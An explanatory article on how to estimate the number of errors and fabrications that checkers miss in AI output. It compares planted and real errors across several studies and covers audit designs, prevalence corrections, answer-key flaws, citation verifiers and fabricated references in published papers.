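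Software engineers studied this question first. They usually plant errors by making mutants, which are copies of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as turning a plus sign into a minus. In 2005 James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche reported that mutants behaved much like real faults, but that hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. In 2014 René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five programs and found that test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. That correlation is enough for ranking test suites, but the planting formula works only if planted and real errors are caught at the same rate.

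Researchers in machine translation were more sceptical. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations, in which the output may repeat itself or have nothing to do with the source. In 2024 OpenAI tested code critics, models trained to point out bugs in AI-written code, on both bugs inserted by contractors and bugs that had occurred naturally.

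### Comparisons on the same material

The most closely matched comparison comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models whether short pieces of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, met their specifications. Forty-two designs each had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by an AI code generator, and a version with a planted bug. The models judged one version at a time, without running it. They gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug, and missed the real bug in 28 (5.6 percent) and the planted bug in 9 (1.8 percent).

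Ten of the 12 models missed fewer mutants than real bugs, one missed equal numbers of each, and one missed a single mutant and no real bugs. The gap remains without the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accounted for 9 of the 28 missed bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. The other 11 models together missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutants.

The models caught 94.4 percent of the real bugs and 98.2 percent of the mutants. This small difference would lead to a large error if someone used the mutants to estimate how many real bugs the models had missed. The models caught 476 real bugs, and 476/0.982 gives a total of about 485, with 9 missed. They actually missed 28, more than three times the estimate, even though the estimated total is only 4 percent too low.

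Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a much wider gap in a system that answers questions from databases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes the queries and the answer, a set of checks scores the evidence, and the system withholds the answer if the score is too low. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each.

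The system withheld every answer with an invented table, a faulty link between tables, a placeholder code treated as a real value, or a number that was not in the results. It withheld 90 percent of those with the wrong time period, 75 percent both of those with the wrong calculation and of those that misread the question, and 70 percent of those that answered only part of it. It withheld 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced by itself.

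All these figures overstate how well the checks catch errors, because the system had already withheld 33 to 42 percent of the same answers before anyone altered them. Among the 301 answers it had not already withheld, the planted errors led it to withhold 264, or 88 percent. The same correction lowers the rate for real errors more. The system withheld 35.7 percent of GPT-5.1's correct answers. If it would have withheld the same share of wrong answers regardless of their errors, then the errors themselves triggered the checks in only about 12 percent of the remaining cases ((43.7 − 35.7)/(100 − 35.7)).

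Even without that correction, the planting formula would badly underestimate the number of wrong answers. A language model labeled 410 of GPT-5.1's answers as wrong, and the system withheld about 179 of those. Dividing 179 by 89 percent, the average catch rate on planted errors, gives an estimated total of about 202, roughly half the labeled number.

The gap can also exist within a single type of error. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write long captions for 1,000 images. Human annotators corrected the factual mistakes, which were the real errors. Another model then inserted new mistakes into the corrected captions, and the researchers tested how many of the wrong words various models could mark.

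| Type of error | Gemini 3 Pro, planted | Gemini 3 Pro, real | GPT-5.4, planted | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 55% | 12% | 63% | 13% |
| Color | 72% | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Kind of object | 61% | 13% | 58% | 11% |
| Position | 63% | 9% | 56% | 12% |
| Text in the image | 88% | 40% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Pro may have missed so much because it was checking its own captions, but GPT-5.4 did about as badly on them. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with no clear gap between planted and real errors, though it marked few wrong words of either kind. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a planted error has exact boundaries, while the "wrong words" in a real error are whichever ones an annotator chose to change. Still, it is hard to believe that scoring explains all of the difference between 72 percent and 10 percent.

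### Results that point the other way

Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) gave AI agents a faulty data pipeline, such as one that feeds a company's revenue report, and asked them to trace the fault to its source. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol located 69 percent of the planted faults but 38 of 39 real ones. Two weaker models did better on the planted faults. DeepSeek V4 Flash located 41 percent of them and 2 of 40 real ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash located 20 percent of them and none of 40 real ones.

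The agents knew that something was wrong, so the test didn't measure whether they would notice an error. It does show that the same planted errors can be harder to catch than real ones for one checker and easier for another. If these figures were catch rates, the planting formula would overestimate the total by 42 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol as the checker and give about an eighth of the true total with DeepSeek.

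Other results suggest that the two kinds of error can be fairly similar. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on peer reviews of scientific papers, after a language model had inserted false claims about the papers into the reviews. They then ran it on 1,161 genuine reviews, in which annotators had identified 20 false claims. The detector found all 20, so at least some of what it learned from the inserted claims applied to real ones.

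This is weaker evidence that the catch rates are equal. With only 20 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 83 percent. The detector also had a false-alarm rate of 22.1 percent. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector flagged about 250 sound reviews, and fewer than one flag in ten was right.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports high scores on both planted and real fabricated references. Its program, CiteTracer, looks up each reference and compares the title, authors, year and other details with the records it finds. It correctly classified 97.1 percent of 2,450 test references, including some in which a language model had altered a detail. It also caught 97.1 percent of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first includes correct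 verdicts on sound references and the second is a catch rate. Still, the program had no obvious trouble with real fabrications, probably because a lookup does not depend on how convincing a reference seems.

The table applies the planting formula to the comparisons that provide both rates. A correct estimate would be 100 in every row.

| Comparison | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated total per 100 real errors |
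|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware bugs, 12 models (Mahmud) | 98% | 94% | 96 |
| Database answers (Venkat and Anjali) | 89% | 44% | 49 |
| Number errors in captions, Gemini 3 Pro (Wang and colleagues) | 55% | 12% | 22 |
| Pipeline faults, GPT-5.6 Sol (Kwok and colleagues) | 69% | 97% | 142 |
| Pipeline faults, DeepSeek V4 Flash (Kwok and colleagues) | 41% | 5% | 12 |

The errors in these estimates vary too much for a standard correction factor to work. Raising estimates by 4 percent, based on the hardware study, would barely improve those for database answers and would make the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol worse.

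### Traces of editing

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, partly because planting leaves signs. Mahmud suggests that a mutant, or planted bug, changes one visible symbol in otherwise correct code, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code the model generated to look right. A checker may notice the odd symbol without understanding the circuit.

Planted errors tend to be confined to a small part of the work, as a study of programming students shows. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 917 students who asked an AI assistant for code. If the code worked, the researchers' software replaced it with a version containing a small planted bug. If it failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. When the first code in a session contained a planted bug, the student's next step succeeded 90 percent of the time,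 compared with 51 percent for a natural bug. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

The students saw which tests had failed, so those success rates do not measure detection. They are not a fair comparison of difficulty either, as Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge. The software injected a bug only after the student's prompt had produced working code, while many natural bugs came from prompts that described the task badly.

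People who plant errors can look for signs that an error was planted and remove some of those signs. In the caption study, the model that inserted the errors could not see the images, so some of the errors might have seemed implausible even to someone reading only the caption. Wang and colleagues therefore had another model read each altered caption without the image, and discarded every planted error it identified. The remaining errors were still much easier to find than real ones.

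Lin and colleagues tested for another kind of trace, the style of the model that inserted the errors. They trained their detectors on errors inserted by one model and tested them on errors inserted by two others. On the basic task of detecting errors, the score changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the detectors hadn't just learned the habits of one model, though the three may share some habits because they are all language models.

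### The mix of types and the difficulty within each

The planted set may also contain the wrong proportions of each type of error. In an early comparison by Kwok and colleagues, the planted and real errors had no type in common. Nearly all the real ones were queries that ran without an error message but did not do what the user intended, while the planted ones included structural damage to the data. In the caption study, 92 planted errors and 1 real error concerned the camera, while 86 planted errors and 8 real ones concerned the scene.

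A detector can seem to perform worse on real errors in general when the real set just contains more errors of a hard type. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a detector for false details in images that an AI model has restored from poor-quality data. Its score is the probability that it ranks a faulty image above a sound one. The detector scored 0.91 on synthetic errors that contradicted the original data, 0.77 on synthetic errors that were consistent with it, and 0.73 on real outputs. If most of the real errors were also consistent with the data, the mix of error types would explain most of the drop from 0.91 to 0.73.

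Litvak proposes reweighting by type, which uses a separate multiplier for each kind of error. This can correct for a planted set whose mix of types differs from that of the real errors. It requires that the planted errors include every type that occurs, that the catch rate for each type is above zero, and that planted and real errors of the same type are equally hard to catch.

The last requirement often fails. In the database study, even if every wrong answer had been of the hardest-to-catch planted type, the estimate would have been 179/0.70 = 256, far below 410. The caption study measured eight error types in both the planted and real sets. For Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest catch rate among these types was 55 percent on planted errors, and the highest was 40 percent on real errors, so no weighting of the planted rates could bring their average down to the real one.

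In the hardware study, planting only mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression would have given a close estimate of the miss rate on real bugs. The models missed 5.0 percent of those mutants and 5.6 percent of real bugs. But nobody would have known to plant only that type without first measuring the miss rate on real bugs.

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted errors of the same type because of what surrounds them. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on AI-written optimization models, notes that a single natural output may contain several interacting hallucinations, whereas each planted case contains one clean error. Venkat and Anjali planted their errors in answers GPT-5.1 had got right, so the questions were probably easier than those it got wrong.

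Matching planted errors to real ones in content is not always enough, at least for training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own work, even though those errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made by themselves.

Suppose that in the running example the planted fabrications are slightly too obvious, so the checker catches 90 percent of the familiar ones and 40 percent of the unfamiliar ones, but only 80 and 20 percent of the real ones. Estimating each type separately gives 160/0.9 ≈ 178 familiar fabrications and 20/0.4 = 50 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 228, when the text actually contains 300. Reweighting cannot correct this underestimate, because the planted fabrications are easier to catch within each type. Traces of editing cause the same problem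 if they make every type of planted fabrication easier to catch.

One compromise, which *Mycelium* calls semi-natural, is to use errors that a model really makes under conditions set up to make them more likely. These errors carry no traces of editing and may be closer to natural errors in how hard they are to catch. But the conditions can still distort the mix of errors, and somebody has to find the errors.

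### Real errors that somebody had already found

The real errors in all these comparisons were also selected, because someone or some test had already caught them. Failed simulation tests had revealed the hardware bugs. Annotators had noticed the false claims in the peer reviews and the mistakes in the captions, and conference chairs had flagged the fabricated references. Contractors had already caught the natural bugs used in OpenAI's work on code critics.

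This matters less if the people who collected the errors used a different method from the checker under test. A simulation can expose a hardware bug that no AI reviewer would recognise by reading the code, so the comparison can include such bugs and count them as misses. If the collectors and the checker rely on the same knowledge or catalogues, the errors the checker misses will tend to be missing from the collection too, and its measured catch rate on real errors will be too high.

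Errors that no available method can expose are missing from both the planted errors and the real errors collected for comparison. In the running example, a collector with the same blind spots as the checker could find at most the 300 catchable fabrications, of which the checker catches 180, or 60 percent. If the planted errors matched those 300 perfectly in type and difficulty, the checker would also catch 60 percent of them, and the match would appear to confirm that they were realistic. The estimate would then be 180/0.6 = 300, which omits the 100 uncatchable fabrications.

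## Audits against settled answers and random samples

Planted errors and collections of known errors are proxies for the errors nobody has found. An audit can avoid proxies by determining which claims in ordinary output are accurate. But people use the word "audit" for three designs that measure different things, and only one of them does this.

### What each kind of audit measures

One way to audit a model is to ask it questions with settled answers and count the wrong replies. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that specialists had already solved. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. That is an error rate of 2 percent, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 11 percent. This kind of test measures how often a model errs before anyone checks its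 work, but not how many of those errors a physicist would notice.

A known-answer test measures how well the checker performs. The auditor mixes items known to be fabricated, such as planted errors, with items known to be sound, and gives them to the checker unlabeled. The test produces a catch rate and a false-positive rate, the share of sound items that the checker flags. It can't show how common fabrications are in ordinary work, because the auditor chose what share of the items were fabricated.

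In a random-sample audit, the auditor draws passages at random from real output and investigates each one, whether or not the checker flagged it. This measures the prevalence of fabrications directly. Comparing the findings with the checker's flags gives the catch rate on real fabrications.

Checking only the flagged passages takes much less work, but it measures precision and can't show how many fabrications the checker missed, because nobody examines the passages it let through. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what partial checking establishes with certainty. Applied to fabrications, it puts the total between the number confirmed and that number plus every item nobody examined. In the running example, where all 180 flags are correct, the total could be anything from 180 to 10,000. Examining some of the unflagged passages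 narrows this range only by the number examined. To draw any conclusion about the rest, the auditor has to select the passages for examination at random.

### Correcting a count of flags

An organisation that knows its checker's error rates can try to correct the number of flags:

estimated total = flags × precision ÷ catch rate

Multiplying a detector's count by its precision removes the false alarms, and dividing the result by its catch rate adds the misses. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used this formula to estimate how much eleven open models invent when they answer questions in 30 languages. They trained a detector to mark invented words, measured its precision and catch rate in each language, and divided the corrected count by the length of the answers. The models' average rates across the languages ranged from 7 to 12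 percent of the text.

The detector's error rates came from answers in which GPT-4 had inserted and labeled false statements. People also labeled the texts in five languages, and the detector did much worse when judged against their labels. In German, its F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, fell from 89.5 to 65.0 out of 100. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the formula depends only on the ratio of precision to catch rate. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.83 between the estimates from the two sets of labels.

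That correlation is weaker support than it seems, because both estimates start from the same flags and would tend to rise and fall together even if both corrections were wrong. In Russian, the rates estimated with GPT-4's labels were about 17 percent higher than those estimated with human labels. Both sets of labels also describe text that GPT-4 had deliberately altered, so neither shows how often the detector catches fabrications the eleven models produced on their own.

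Precision is also hard to carry over from a test set, because it depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose nobody confirms the flags in the running example, and the checker also flags 2 percent of the 9,600 sound passages. That adds 192 false alarms to the 180 real catches, for a total of 372 flags and a precision of 48 percent. On a test set in which half the items are fabricated, the same checker would have a precision of 96 percent. Using 96 percent in the estimate gives 372 × 0.96 / 0.45, or about 790 fabrications, nearly twice the true number.

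A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening avoids this problem by using the false-positive rate instead. Let q be the share of passages flagged, r the catch rate, f the false-positive rate and θ the prevalence. Flags come from fabrications caught and from sound passages wrongly flagged, so:

q = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for prevalence gives:

θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

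In the running example this is (0.0372 − 0.02) / (0.45 − 0.02) = 0.04, or 400 fabrications in 10,000 passages.

Both corrections fail if the catch rate on the test set differs from the catch rate on live output. The table holds the 372 live flags and their true precision of 48 percent constant, and changes only the test set used to estimate the catch rate.

| Fabrications in the test set | Measured catch rate | Flags × precision ÷ catch rate | Rogan-Gladen |
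|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds, in the true proportions | 45% | 400 | 400 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar only | 60% | 300 | 297 |
| Familiar only | 80% | 225 | 221 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is even more sensitive to the false-positive rate when fabrications are rare. If a test measured that rate as 1 percent instead of the true 2 percent, the estimate would be 618. If it measured 3 percent, the estimate would be 171.

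In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, deals with this problem every day. A language model labels a sample of content, and the company estimates what share of views went to material that breaks its rules. If 0.1 percent of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues also show algebraically that a test set assembled for convenience gives the wrong error rates if the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed or risky content, though they do not report a case in which this happened. To avoid such errors, they have people recheck a random part of the sample the model labels.

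An auditor who has people check a random sample of live output could also estimate prevalence directly from that sample, instead of using it to correct an AI judge's estimate. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches using eight models' answers to about 8,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Each model also judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairings. Correcting the AI judge would have required fewer human verdicts than an equally precise random audit in only 6 of those pairings, and in none on a second set of questions that included images.

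A judge can be right most of the time and still be a poor tool for this kind of estimate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored nearly as well, because about 81 percent of the answers were right. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts would have taken four times as many human verdicts as a direct audit.

By the same formula, correcting the count of 372 unconfirmed flags in the running example would take more than three times as many settled items as a direct audit. Most of those items would be sound passages, which are needed to measure the small false-positive rate. An organisation that confirms every flag avoids that extra work, but has to do the work of confirming them.

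### Drawing a random sample of real output

In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 passages contains 40 fabrications on average. If an auditor settles every sampled passage correctly, multiplying the number found by ten gives an estimate that averages 400 and usually lies between 280 and 520. The estimate requires no assumption about the checkers' independence or about how closely planted errors resemble real ones. However, the auditor must investigate all 1,000 passages, about 960 of which will turn out to be sound.

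The method requires the auditor to find the truth. An auditor who rereads the passages the way the checker did would find 18 of the 40 fabrications and estimate a total of 180, the same as the checker's own count. An auditor who recognises everything except the uncatchable fabrications would estimate 300, the same figure as a known-answer test that omits them. A larger sample would only narrow the range around 300.

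Auditors can reduce this error by recording "unsettled" as a separate verdict. Suppose the uncatchable fabrications are invented interviews "on file", and the text also cites 200 genuine interviews that outsiders can't inspect. The sample would then contain about 30 recognised fabrications and 30 unsettled passages. Before allowing for chance, the total would lie between 300, if all the unsettled passages were sound, and 600, if all were fabricated. This range is wide, but it includes the true total, and the auditor can use the unsettled passages to identify which interview records to request.

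### Looking where the misses are

If someone has already confirmed the checker's flags, the auditor can check only unflagged passages. If the auditor samples 1,000 of the 9,820 unflagged passages and adds the estimated number of missed fabrications to the 180 confirmed catches, the estimated total would usually fall between about 315 and 485.

A smaller audit may find no misses. If none of n randomly chosen passages is fabricated, the 95 percent upper limit on the share fabricated is about 3/n, by the rule of three. This is because, if a share p of all passages were fabricated, the sample would contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3.

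If an auditor examined 100 unflagged passages in the running example and found no fabrications, up to 3 percent of the unflagged passages, or about 295, could still be fabricated. The true share is 2.2 percent, and at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no fabrications about one time in ten. To rule out more than 50 misses, an auditor would have to examine about 590 passages and find no fabrications. These limits assume that the auditor would have recognised a fabrication, so they don't apply to uncatchable ones.

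Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by oversampling material where they expect misses. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 passages deal with obscure subjects and contain all the unfamiliar and uncatchable fabrications. Setting aside the checker's catches leaves 1,980 obscure passages, with 180 fabrications among them, and 7,840 ordinary passages, with 40. An auditor who can settle every passage takes 500 from each group. Each fabrication found in the obscure group represents about 4, and each one in the ordinary group about 16. The estimated total still averages 400 but would usually lie between about 335 and 465, a narrower range than before.

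Without the weights, the estimate would be wrong. The two samples would together contain about 48 fabrications in 1,000 passages, and treating them as one random sample would give about 471 misses and 651 fabrications in total.

Dobi and colleagues use a similar method at Pinterest. An existing safety model scores each item for risk, and items with higher scores are more likely to be selected. The score affects only which items get checked, not how they are judged, and the weights correct for the unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by number of views alone. Every item has some chance of selection, however low its score, so that the sample can include violations the safety model could not recognise.

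Oversampling can also make an estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, favoring high-risk items very strongly made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as favoring them moderately, because a few low-risk items with huge weights dominated the estimate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human verdicts, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many verdicts went to small groups that hardly affected the total.

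### Errors in the answer key

Every audit depends on its answer key, the record of which items are true and false, and that key may be too narrow. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions and had three AI models answer from the altered passages. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. The key recorded only whether an answer repeated the altered fact, so a flag on any other answer counted as a false alarm, even if that answer contained a different error.

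The main analysis produced 209 such apparent false alarms. A person reviewed 25 of them and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found another real error, in 2 the key was wrong, and 1 was unclear. One answer, for example, avoided the altered fact but credited an accounting rule to the wrong American regulator.

Measured against the key, the judges' precision was 1,139/(1,139 + 209), or 84 percent, which appears to be far too low. By the rule of three, at most about 12 percent of the apparent false alarms would be genuine. But that limit holds only for a random selection, and Selvam and Ghosh had capped the number of cases from each category. They also note that their one reviewer took a strict view of what contradicts a source.

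An answer key can also omit errors that its writers missed. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot replies to medical questions, split into short sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked errors, and GPT-5 also looked for them. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. A single first-round annotator had caught 20 or 21 percent of the errors in the resulting keys.

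In the sections where all the first-round annotators agreed, they had marked six errors. GPT-5 found five of them, but it flagged so many other sections that its precision was 2 percent. After the rulings on disputed sections were added to the key, its precision on the same flags rose to 90 percent. Anyone who had used the first key to correct the number of flags would have dismissed nearly all the real errors as false alarms.

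Cecil and Freedman did not send a random sample of undisputed sections for a ruling, so errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 missed are still absent from the key. That makes the measured catch rates too high. The experts and fact-checkers also read comments explaining each suspected error, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them, which could bias the rates downward. When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for two fact-checkers.

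Even specialists' worked solutions can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers as incorrect, but when they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case, so grading against the original solutions would have overstated the model's error rate.

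Rechecking only the disagreements can bias the result in the model's favor. If a specialist and the model make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve the problems, which makes shared mistakes more plausible. An auditor can guard against this by also rechecking a random sample of the matching answers.

### A test of citation verifiers

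*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a known-answer test for programs and models that check references. Its 2,526 entries are either genuine or contain one of 14 kinds of error, from a dead DOI to an entirely invented paper. On the 1,119 entries used for the main comparison, the checkers' false-positive rates ranged from 4 to 70 percent.

The table applies some of the measured rates to a hypothetical 10,000 references, of which 200, or 2 percent, are fabricated. The models worked without looking anything up, and the DOI check tested only whether each reference's DOI resolved.

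| Verifier | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Fabrications caught | Fabrications missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check | 22% | 4% | 44 | 156 | 421 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 95 | 105 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 181 | 19 | 1,509 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 167 | 33 | 4,028 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 182 | 18 | 6,880 | 3% |

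DeepSeek-V3.2 misses the fewest fabrications only because it flags most of the references on the list. Kim and colleagues conclude that a verifier's usability depends largely on its false-positive rate, because people have to investigate every flag. Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its catch rate to 97 percent and its false-positive rate to 48 percent. It tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it, although no single database lists every real paper.

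For most of the models, the hardest errors to catch were real papers credited to the wrong authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Models checking a list with many such errors would miss more than the table suggests. Most of the erroneous entries are synthetic, so the catch rates may not apply to references that models invent on their own.

The false-positive rates don't carry over well either. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 76 percent on papers from 2024 and 2025, which were not in its training data. Suppose 2 percent of a list of such papers were fabricated. GPT-5.1 would flag about 76 percent of the list. With the old false-positive rate of 41 percent and sensitivity of 84 percent, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give an estimated prevalence of (0.76 − 0.41) / (0.84 − 0.41), or about 80 percent.

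Time alone can have a similar effect, because companies change the models they serve. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the main set rose from 7 percent in May 2026 to 15 percent in September.

A later check of HALLMARK's answer key found that 27 papers listed as fabricated in the main set were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8, so both models had received credit for false alarms. The key also counts a real paper with the wrong venue as a hallucination, so its definition covers more than invented sources. Kim and colleagues found that changing the definition can change which verifier ranks first.

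### Chatbots on voting logistics

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14 percent of the October answers were wrong or outdated. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

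These are error rates before anyone checks the answers. An outdated deadline is an error, but it isn't a fabrication if the chatbot took it from an old web page. To estimate how many errors went undetected, an auditor would need to know how often voters noticed a wrong answer or looked up the official one. The 14 percent is a share of the answers in the test, and the share among answers voters received could differ because some chatbots have many more users than others. Pinterest measures violations by views instead of by items for the same reason.

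Test conditions can also affect the results. According to McQue, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

The choice of questions also affects the result. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate audit of chatbots on US voting, found that 29 percent of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12 percent could meaningfully mislead a voter. ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Chatbots might do better on a typical voter's questions, so the 29 percent can't be applied to the whole country.

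Settled answers hold only for a particular time and place. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election. An auditor therefore has to date each entry in the answer key and check it again before reusing it. Otherwise, after a deadline changes, the auditor will mark the old date right and the new one wrong.

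### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

A weakness of known-answer tests is that people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. Crime laboratories have long faced this problem because their accreditation requires regular proficiency tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) stated that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking such a test. Its quality division, which knows the right answers, had begun to prepare mock cases that looked like real ones, and analysts in five of its sections could no longer tell the difference.

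A blind case goes through the same steps as real evidence, so it can also expose a mislabeled sample or a reporting mistake. When the programme started, Peter Stout, then the laboratory's vice president, said the aim was "to challenge the system in a representative way" (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the laboratory submitted 317 blind blood samples between September 2015 and July 2018, of which 89 contained no alcohol. Even if the laboratory found no alcohol in any of those 89, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.4 percent by the rule of three.

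A publisher could test its checkers in the same way by mixing documents with known fabrications into their ordinary work, then withdrawing those documents before publication. Unlike airport screeners, who learn at once whether a threat image was a test, the checkers would learn which documents were tests only later. The test would therefore measure their catch rate at their normal level of effort. The test documents would still need the same mix of fabrications as real ones, which is harder to arrange than a blood sample with a set alcohol level.

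## Fabricated references in published papers and court filings

Researchers have measured fabricated references better than any other kind of fabrication, because anyone can usually look up whether a cited work exists. Free databases such as PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex list most of the scholarly literature, so a program can check millions of references by title, author and place of publication, and the check requires no expertise in their subjects. A published paper's authors, reviewers and editors have also all missed or let through any fabricated reference that remains in it.

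Looking up a reference to confirm that it exists will not catch a real work cited for a claim it does not support. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, calls wholly invented references the "tip of the iceberg" for this reason in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Looking up a reference also can't show whether an AI invented it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) describes a non-existent article cited by papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suspects copying errors, though the citing papers came from such poor sources that their dates may be wrong.

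### Two audits of PubMed Central

PubMed Central is a free archive of biomedical papers. In May 2026, two research groups published audits of its references, with very different results. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), estimated 8,140 in August 2025 alone.

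The gap is even wider per paper. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), Topaz's group found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27 percent of references were fabricated in August 2025. The papers in their sample averaged 51 references, so their estimate equals about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the rate Topaz's group found.

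Much of the difference may come from the references that Topaz's group could not check. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. A program retrieved the database record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the printed reference. After filters removed likely false alarms from the mismatches, the program searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated, while one that existed under a different identifier counted as an error.

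This procedure works only for references that have an identifier. Of the 125.6 million references, 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed assigns to each article it lists, and HealthDay reports that the audit excluded the other 23 percent. (Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, write that a DOI was enough, but the news reports mention only PubMed identifiers.)

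Including the excluded references would raise the rate only from 51 to about 66 per 10,000 papers if fabrications were equally common among them. They are probably much more common there, because PubMed has no number for an article that does not exist. An invented reference can carry a number only if a person or program attached a different article's number to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers' matching software does this, which is plausible, but the reader gave no data on how often it happens.

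About 1.2 percent of the excluded references would have to be fabricated to explain the whole gap. That rate is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues estimated 1.9 percent for SSRN, an archive of social science papers. It would also be easy to test by drawing 2,000 references without PubMed identifiers from recent papers and looking each one up by hand. The sample would contain about 24 fabrications if the rate were 1.2 percent, but probably none if it were the rate Topaz's group found among references with identifiers.

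The two groups also counted different things. Topaz's group counted a reference only if it failed every test, so an invented title that resembled a real one could be missed. CIDRAP reports that the system's precision was 91 percent, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 4,046 were actual fabrications. Retraction Watch reports that the researchers validated the approach on 500 records, and quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane saying that the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. Practical Neurology says the validation estimated precision but not the share of fabrications the system caught, so nobody can scale the 4,046 up to a total.

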